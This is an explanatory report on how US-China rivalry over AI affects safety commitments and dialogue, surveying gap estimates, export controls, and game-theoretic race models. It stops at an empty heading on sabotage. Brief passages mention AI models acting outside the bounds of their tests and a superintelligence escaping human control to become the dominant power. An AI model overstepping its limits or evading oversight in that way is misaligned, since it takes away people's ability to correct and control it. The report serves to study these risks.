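# How US-China competition over AI affects safety dialogue, and how rivalry could be made to reward safety

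## The two powers, the risks and the kinds of talks

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in the United States or China. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Many experts also think it could cause catastrophic harm, especially if people lost control of it, and that developers need time to make it safe. It is hard for developers to take that time if they expect a competitor to use the delay to get ahead. When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

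This raises the questions of whether the rivalry weakens the safety promises that companies and governments make, and the talks between them, and whether competition could instead reward the more careful competitor. Washington and Beijing restarted official talks on AI in 2026, so we can now also ask what such talks can achieve while the rivalry continues.

### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A general model can write software, answer medical questions and do office work, whereas a narrow system does one kind of job. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved performance by using more data and computing power. The computing power comes from specialised chips, which is why chips matter so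 much in the politics of AI.

In the United States, the companies competing at the frontier are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. The technology groups Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have their own model families. Even the food-delivery company Meituan released a model in June 2026, LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. A safety commitment by three companies would therefore cover most of the American frontier, while a Chinese commitment would have to bind many firms, some of them newcomers.

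The two industries also release their models differently. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs proprietary. Users reach the models through the company's servers, so the company can watch for abuse or withdraw a model. Many Chinese developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. In *Two Loops* (2026), the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, linked this difference to national strategy. American labs have bet on superior hardware. China has fewer advanced chips but steady state support, and has organised around open development and the rapid use of AI across its economy.

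The debate uses two terms for future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between people and frogs or field mice. Since September 2026 the US government has made the second term ambiguous by using "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. President Donald Trump prefers the label, and according to the White House China agreed to use it too. A US standards agency titled a November notice *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), where a year earlier it would have written "AI-driven". SI therefore usually means ordinary AI in official American texts from that autumn on, while superintelligence keeps its stronger sense elsewhere.

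### The gap in late 2026

Chinese models trail American ones by roughly half a year, with most estimates between three and nine months. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of its capability index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own engineers conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) put the lag at up to nine months.

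Chinese accounts tend to be more optimistic. In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. It also cited Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who measured a performance difference of around 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. A small percentage and a lag of several months can both be right, because one compares scores and the other compares dates. For example, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have scored about eight points below the best closed ones on its index. That is only about 5 percent of the 150 points scored by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, yet it amounted to a delay of four months.

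The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 percent on tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). CAISI cautioned that it based its estimate for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, whereas it had tested other models more widely. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

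All these figures describe the gap while American companies are going at close to full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that a decision about slowing down depends on how large the gap would be if those companies slowed. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they take from American work through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The estimates in months don't show how much of China's progress depends on American work. If much of it does, slower American progress would slow China's as well, and caution would set the United States back less than its leaders fear. If most of it is homegrown, the gap would close.

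### Dangers that cross borders

Misuse by third parties is the most familiar danger. A terrorist group or criminal gang could use AI to break into computer networks or help design a biological weapon, even from outside the country that built the model. Analysts told ABC News that AI-aided terrorism could endanger both countries. Open weights make this danger worse because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and the British institute calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible. Both states have reason to keep such tools from terrorists, but neither has shown the same interest in giving up AI-aided hacking by its own agencies. Their common ground therefore extends little beyond misuse by third parties.

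A military accident or misreading could start a war that neither government intended. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AI makes this more likely. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. States that fear falling behind may be tempted to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments can look at the same facts and each conclude that it would win. The fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others, underlies these risks. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure, but the fear could still make a state quick to strike first. It also contributes to a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures look threatening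 to the other and provoke countermeasures. The United States and China both want to avoid an accidental war, but their shared interest is only partial because each also wants a military edge and has secrets to keep.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their makers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. There were limited warnings of this in 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts how models from both countries, including OpenAI's and Moonshot's Kimi K3, acted outside the bounds of their tests. At the extreme, a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the dominant power, and it would then matter little which country had built it. Of the three dangers, this is the one both states share the strongest interest in preventing, at least in principle. But people disagree about how likely it is, and a government that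 thinks it unlikely will give up little to avoid it.

A fourth fear is of being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues count it among the dangers of a race, but the two countries cannot prevent it together, because one can stay ahead only if the other stays behind. How leaders rank this fear matters a great deal, because a government that fears coming second more than losing control of its AI systems will risk losing control to avoid falling behind.

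### Commitments, talks and export controls

A safety commitment is a promise by a company or state to test, limit or delay AI in order to reduce danger. A company may promise to examine a model for hacking ability before release, or to hold it back if the safeguards fail. Governments can make such promises about their own military systems and can press companies to make them too. The Trump administration, for instance, runs a pre-release review of frontier models that the German Marshall Fund describes as strident though nominally voluntary. These promises are easy to keep until a rival is close behind. People who expect them to fail usually assume a safety-speed trade-off, which means that taking care over safety uses up time or reduces performance. If so, competition can turn into a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others do or may. The usual proposed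 remedy is verification, meaning ways for one side to check that the other keeps a promise.

Safety dialogue means talks between rivals about AI dangers. In official talks (Track 1), participants speak for their governments and can commit them. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 to launch such a dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* At the leaders' September summit, the two governments set up a channel for discussing the risks and benefits of AI and scheduled a further exchange for November, ABC News reported. Unofficial talks (Track 2) bring together scientists, former officials and company staff who speak for themselves. These participants can test ideas without conceding anything and can keep meeting when relations between the governments are bad, but nothing they agree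 on is binding. A joint statement by American and Chinese scientists is therefore evidence that experts can agree, but only weak evidence that their governments will.

Export controls are US legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. They matter for safety because a country with a secure lead could slow down with less risk of losing it. There is fair evidence that the controls hold back Chinese labs. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that these labs lack computing power both because of the controls and because they have less capital. In January 2026, AI leaders from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also named the controls as a constraint, though an analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suspected them of lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia's chips.

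That permission had become an issue because the Chinese government restricts the trade too. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that by late April Nvidia had not sold China any of its powerful H200 AI chips, and that the US commerce secretary said Beijing had not let companies buy them. Smugglers also evade the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argues that such loopholes and large-scale distillation have allowed those labs to stay close to their US rivals, and it wants tighter rules.

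### Three rivalries

People who speak of "the AI race" often treat three contests with different prizes as one. The contest between the American and Chinese states is about military and economic power. Trump had it in mind when he told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". People disagree about how far China is racing in the same sense, and Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

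Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and their closest competitor is often in the same country. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, slowed his company's development in September 2026 and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Gul finds the same domestic pressure in China, where firms compete with one another as fiercely as with their overseas rivals.

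Model exporters want foreign users, and Chinese firms are doing well at attracting them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days in September and October 2026. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with about 55 trillion, China Daily reported. A firm can attract foreign users without the most capable model if its model is cheap, open and good enough.

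Distinguishing these rivalries matters because their remedies differ. An American law could restrain Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together without Beijing's consent. A treaty between the two governments might not change the competition for customers. Foreign buyers could reward safer models if they chose to ask for them, even when relations between Washington and Beijing are at their worst. It can also be tempting to present one rivalry as another, since an executive who is mainly worried about another American company may find it more persuasive in Washington to talk about China.

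### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models of a race show what follows from given assumptions about prizes and risks, and which assumption matters most to the result, but they cannot show that the assumptions fit Washington and Beijing. Strategic arguments about whether to win first, deter or cooperate are less rigorous, but they can account for politics that the models leave out. They are usually weakest where they rely on a guess about how the other side will react.

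Official and company texts are better evidence of how leaders want to be seen than of what they intend. Conduct is stronger evidence of intent because it is harder to fake. If a company drops a safety test soon after a rival's release, that counts for more than its published principles, although the timing alone does not prove that the release caused the decision. The record of government talks shows what the two states have been willing to sign and what made them walk away, but that record is short, and one summit can change the conclusions drawn from it.

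Earlier rivalries, such as the nuclear one between the United States and the Soviet Union, show that enemies can cooperate on safety while they compete, though AI may differ too much from nuclear weapons for the lesson to apply. Simulated races let researchers vary one condition at a time, which is impossible with historical cases, but the players don't face the stakes that governments do. Surveys record what people say they believe or would support. Technical studies can establish which safety work rivals could share without giving away an advantage and which promises inspectors could check, but not whether either government would let the inspectors in. Proposals to reward safety are mostly untested, so the test for them is whether a selfish competitor would still go along.

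## What mathematical models of a technology race predict

A race model describes a rivalry using a few quantities, such as the size of the lead and the value of winning, and predicts what each competitor would do if it cared only about its own payoff. The predicted outcome without an agreement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. This outcome can be worse for every competitor than one they could have agreed on.

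### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, introduced the model that much later work extends. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

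A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Winning this way is worth about s − d to the laggard. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard therefore holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without letting the laggard overtake it, so it chooses s = d/e,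 or complete safety if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For a lead of 0.3 it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the laggard would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth about 0.3, the same as staying behind (half of the leader's 0.6). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win at just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing, so the leader can't be that careful without being overtaken.

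The three rows differ only in the teams' attitude to each other. Doubling the lead has the same effect on safety as halving the enmity. This gives some support to the argument that export controls give the leader room to be cautious, since they are meant to widen the American lead. But controls may also make the two states more hostile. If they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader would still choose a safety level of 0.5.

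### How information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know more about capabilities. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They drew each capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of 0% with no information, 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

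In a race between two teams, a team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would improve that chance only a little, and would make its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety because they are likely to lose otherwise. But a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which is fairly rare. When teams know each other's capability too, a team cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

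Private information can also be riskier than public information. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information, and it is still lowest, at 50%, with no information. Friendlier teams have less reason to cut safety when the race is close, so public information does less harm.

Extra competitors usually raise the risk. In the example with e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% with no information and from 42% to 67% with public information. Some developers join a race to make it safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the example of Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a correction to competitors whose AI he considered misaligned. Even a sincere entrant adds to the pressure on everyone else.

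Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, decisiveness, m, sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and over 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the older model.

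When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so even close rivals stay careful. In the paper's main numerical example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. Below that, openness helps, because a state that is far behind can see that it would gain little by taking risks. The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his arsenal, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was behind. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles, while it had 40. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, because it was chosen as an illustration.

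Whether the two countries should publish what their AI systems can do therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when developers know how to turn resources into results. That describes much of frontier AI, where more data and computing power have brought steady improvements. Whether it describes superintelligence is less clear, because nobody knows what building one would take. Both models also concern information about capability. Information about how carefully a rival is behaving can have a very different effect, and we can learn little about it from either model.

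### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

A simpler game, in which each state either takes care or races, shows why knowing a rival's behaviour can help. The table gives one state's payoff, and the other state faces the same choice.

| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 1 |

If a state that races alone gets 5, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both states race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful does little to change this, since each state would gain by breaking it even if it fully trusted the other.

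If racing alone is worth only 3, a state does best to be careful when its rival is careful. Suppose a state believes that its rival will be careful with probability p. Being careful is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so being careful is better when p is above 50%. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.

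In the trust dilemma, talks can work through reassurance, because evidence that raises p from 40% to 60% is enough to change a state's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't work and the payoffs have to change. The two states could change them by making a voluntary commitment with a penalty for breaking it. If a state that races alone loses 2, its payoff falls to 3 and the game becomes a trust dilemma. If the same penalty also applies when both states race, the payoff from mutual racing falls to −1 and care is the better choice whatever the rival does. The two states then don't need to trust each other, but someone must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty on both great powers.

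People who disagree about which game the United States and China are playing often disagree about what to count as a payoff. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma and measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone therefore loses security, and if making AI follow human intentions slows progress, competition reduces that work to a minimum. This measure leaves out the harm from an AI disaster. The paper argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. If a state gives the future danger more weight, the payoff from racing alone falls, for example from 5 to 3.

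The two countries may be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for how language models behave in such games, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A government might refuse to slow its progress towards more powerful models but be willing to adopt a safety practice if the other government did too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a catastrophe must be to change states' incentives to race. In its model, two states either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and losing control is worth −C. Suppose, as a simplification, that the states are equal, that the winner takes everything, and that a state is certain to finish first if it races while the other pauses. Racing alone is then worth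 0.85 − 0.15C. A joint pause is worth 0.5, because it gives each state an even chance of a safe win later. Racing alone is therefore the more attractive option unless a government considers a catastrophe more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good.

The full model also includes the size of the lead, the value of winning and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It has four possible outcomes. When C is high enough, both states pause. When C is low, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Intermediate values of C produce either a trust dilemma or an outcome called subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Subversion is close to what many Americans fear from China. Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible make a pause more attractive, because neither state is sure that it would gain anything by racing.

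Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had already argued in "The Manhattan Trap" that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues show that this depends on the numbers assumed. Their figure of 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their main point, which does not depend on the exact figure, is that a pause can serve a state's own interests if its leaders think losing control would be bad enough and likely enough.

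### When better safety invites more risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that better safety technology can lead states to deploy dangerous systems sooner. They call this risk compensation. States that feel protected may take more risks with weapons, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster.

In one model, two states gradually learn how to use a new technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker but safer version that it understands well, or deploy its most powerful version, which is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. In one example, enmity is 0.3 on a scale where a disaster counts as a loss of 1. If the risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version is below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if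 the laggard catches up, the states use only the safer version.

Now suppose researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15%. Each use is safer, but both states deploy it immediately. With the model's other settings unchanged, the overall chance of a disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. A larger reduction, to 2% for example, would make the race safer, because the lower risk would outweigh the effect of faster deployment.

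Risk compensation happens only when fear of an accident is holding states back, so the finding is not a reason for rivals to avoid safety research. If enmity is so high that states would deploy their most powerful systems anyway, every improvement in safety reduces the danger. The finding is most relevant to AI weapons and other systems that governments have so far been reluctant to use, because a modest advance in safety might make those systems seem safe enough to deploy.

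Stafford and colleagues also question whether a close race is always the most dangerous. A state that is far behind may give up, and one that is level can wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is behind but still has a chance may take a large risk because it sees no other way to win. When enmity is high and even a less advanced system can be decisive, the danger falls if this laggard catches up. Holding China back could therefore make the race safer if it put victory out of reach, or more dangerous if it left China behind but still able to win. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes another approach, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both would keep this bargain out of self-interest.

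### Races in which rivals can respond

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once, but real competitors make many decisions and watch each other. Domingos and Han instead model a repeated race, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) adapts to test people and language models. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development always earns more in that round and can help a company win a prize of 100 at the end, but each unsafe choice adds to the company's own risk of disaster. A company will never choose safety if it considers only the current round, but it may if it considers the whole race.

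*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives rivals more freedom to respond by letting two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, on a scale where a firm's top development speed is 1. There is no risk while the best model stays within that knowledge. Once it goes beyond, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. In the paper, "pacing" means developing AI only as fast as safety knowledge allows.

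The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the limit. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer stable. Between these values, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the trust dilemma. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

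In one case in this middle range, the danger is 0.9 and the rival is determined to race. A leader that slows down and then starts racing again earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, while a leader that races from the start earns 0.3448. That difference of only about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. If the rival were willing to slow down once it had caught up, both firms would do better by slowing down.

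Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier in this model, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. Stafford and colleagues describe risk compensation, in which a single safety advance can make a dangerous system tempting to use, but steady progress lets competitors keep growing without taking that risk.

Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models internal for a time before releasing them, so a firm that secretly breaks a promise can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, but when the danger is high, it survives however long the delay is.

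Information about rivals can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the race involves one decision or many. In a race with one decision, learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners. If there are many decisions, a firm that sees a rival speed up can respond, and the threat of that response can keep both careful. Published benchmark scores may therefore increase the pressure to race, while a reliable way to check development speeds would reduce it. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

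Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might shorten the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If every company had to devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, and that share were set to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. The race is faster and riskier because each company wants to win the commercial prize and bears only part of the danger it creates.

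Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the contrast with the common rule is a result. The rule is also very strict. According to the paper's formula, extending the period to 69 months would leave less than 0.1% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a pause. A milder cut would add little delay because the total supply of computing power keeps growing. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% would extend the period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

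Gan's model also suggests that safety audits cannot replace a limit on speed. In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the government's new name for AI in general), which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, each company would still gain as much from speeding up as before. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. One company slowing down alone would also achieve little, because its competitors would only partly match the slowdown.

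In this model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private. The United States and China are even further from that ideal, because most of the openness is on the Chinese side. An American company that wants to stay ahead of open Chinese models still has a reason to hurry.

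### Testing the shared assumptions

Most of these models assume that safety precautions slow a team down, and the size of the slowdown matters a great deal. If precautions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues slowed a team only half as much, so that its score was c − s/2, the leader could choose a safety level of 2d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the risk of disaster would then fall from 70% to 40%, as it would if enmity were halved instead.

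Some safety methods also make AI models more capable, which gives companies a selfish reason to use them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But the gain in capability also makes a government less willing to share such methods with a rival. And some precautions don't improve the product. A company that delays a release for months of testing, for example, loses time even if the tests go well.

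The assumption that one competitor wins everything also raises the predicted danger. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any lead short-lived. If so, losing the race would be less disastrous, and enmity in the models should be set lower. Several companies already sell successful AI models. But a government convinced that the first superintelligence will decide everything may race even if it is wrong.

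A race can also look worse when a model drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Under that assumption, a careful leader protects everyone, but in reality the loser may also have dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the more the loser's conduct affects overall safety, the less careful both states become, because each gets less protection from its own precautions and is tempted to leave the effort to the other.

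Finally, the models treat each competitor as one decision-maker with one level of enmity, although the companies within each country also compete with one another. Relations between the two countries also depend on who is involved. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. The two governments have cooperated much less. Scientists may be in a trust dilemma, or simply cooperating, while their defence ministries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a single number for enmity cannot represent both.

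Governments can also disagree about the danger. Suppose one doubts that anyone could lose control of AI and puts the payoff from racing alone at 5, while the other takes the risk seriously and puts it at 3. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer both to be careful, but if it knows how the first judges the payoffs, it will race too. Building trust would not help them until their views of the risk were more similar.

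## Arguments for winning first, deterring or cooperating

The value of winning and the fear of losing are inputs to race models. Strategists disagree about how large they are for the United States and China, and about what the two governments should do. Some want the United States to build superintelligence before China can. Others expect each government to threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close, and think the threat could keep both from trying. Critics of racing want the two governments to agree not to race.

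### Winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind it. Once AI systems can do AI research without human help, each generation builds a better one, so the leader pulls further ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could then be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. The leader could turn that advantage into military power through superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

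Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but break it into four premises:

- Someone could build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it, while rivals do not, gains a decisive advantage.
- A country's security depends on who gains that advantage.
- Another country is already racing or probably will.

Americans who favour racing usually defend it on security grounds, saying that an authoritarian government could use AI to make its rule permanent. The US government has adopted much of this language. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. In 2024 the USCC urged Congress to fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

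Supporters also argue that winning would make AI safer. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead large enough that it could give up part of it to spend extra time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Some supporters add that safety researchers need powerful AI to study and to help with their research, so slowing the development of frontier AI would slow safety work too.

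Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also oppose racing, but they give an example in which it looks rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider a Chinese superintelligence as disastrous as losing control of their own, whether or not China keeps control of it. Building one then looks safer. But small changes reverse the result. Holding back would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%, or if building one also carried a risk of war above about 11% and leaders considered that war as bad as losing control.

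A weakness of the plan is that it relies on the same lead both to win the race and to allow time for safety. If a few months are enough to decide the race, a leader that spends them on safety risks giving up its advantage. Otherwise, coming first matters less. American models are only about half a year ahead, and theft could shrink that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level means a company can withstand a determined attack by a leading state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

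A supporter of racing could reply that the United States should improve security and tighten export controls, and that even a small American lead is better than a Chinese one. That is reasonable if American leaders would use the lead to proceed carefully. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would, because the Trump administration has said it aims for global AI dominance and has shown little concern for alignment. The administration's pre-release reviews of frontier models are some evidence against this view, but reviewing models is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of a lead.

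### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A state with a decisive advantage over China or the United States would need a way to avoid nuclear retaliation. It could try to destroy the other side's weapons before launch, which would require finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or try to shoot the missiles down in flight. Some strategists worry that superintelligence could do both.

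James Fearon argues against this in "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution", a 2025 essay in a collection from the research organisation RAND. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a nuclear state could respond with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sceptics also point out that a brilliant weapon design still has to be procured and produced before an army can use it, which gives the other side time to adapt.

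The attacker would also need near-perfect results. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. If the victim could still launch 100 warheads and the attacker's defences stopped 97 of them, the other three could destroy three cities. The attacker's leaders would have to decide before attacking whether to trust a defence never used in a nuclear war.

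Rendall and colleagues reply that people can't judge the limits of an intelligence far beyond their own. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as biological warfare would have been before people knew about viruses. Their argument is a good reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, though it gives no reason to expect one.

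Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different doubt, which would apply even without nuclear weapons. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. In that case, a state would have to get far ahead to dominate, and stay there while its rivals copied, stole or sabotaged its work.

Even if these doubts are right, false beliefs about AI could cause a war. A government that wrongly thought a rival could suddenly locate all its submarines might put its nuclear forces on high alert or use them early.

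### Threatening sabotage

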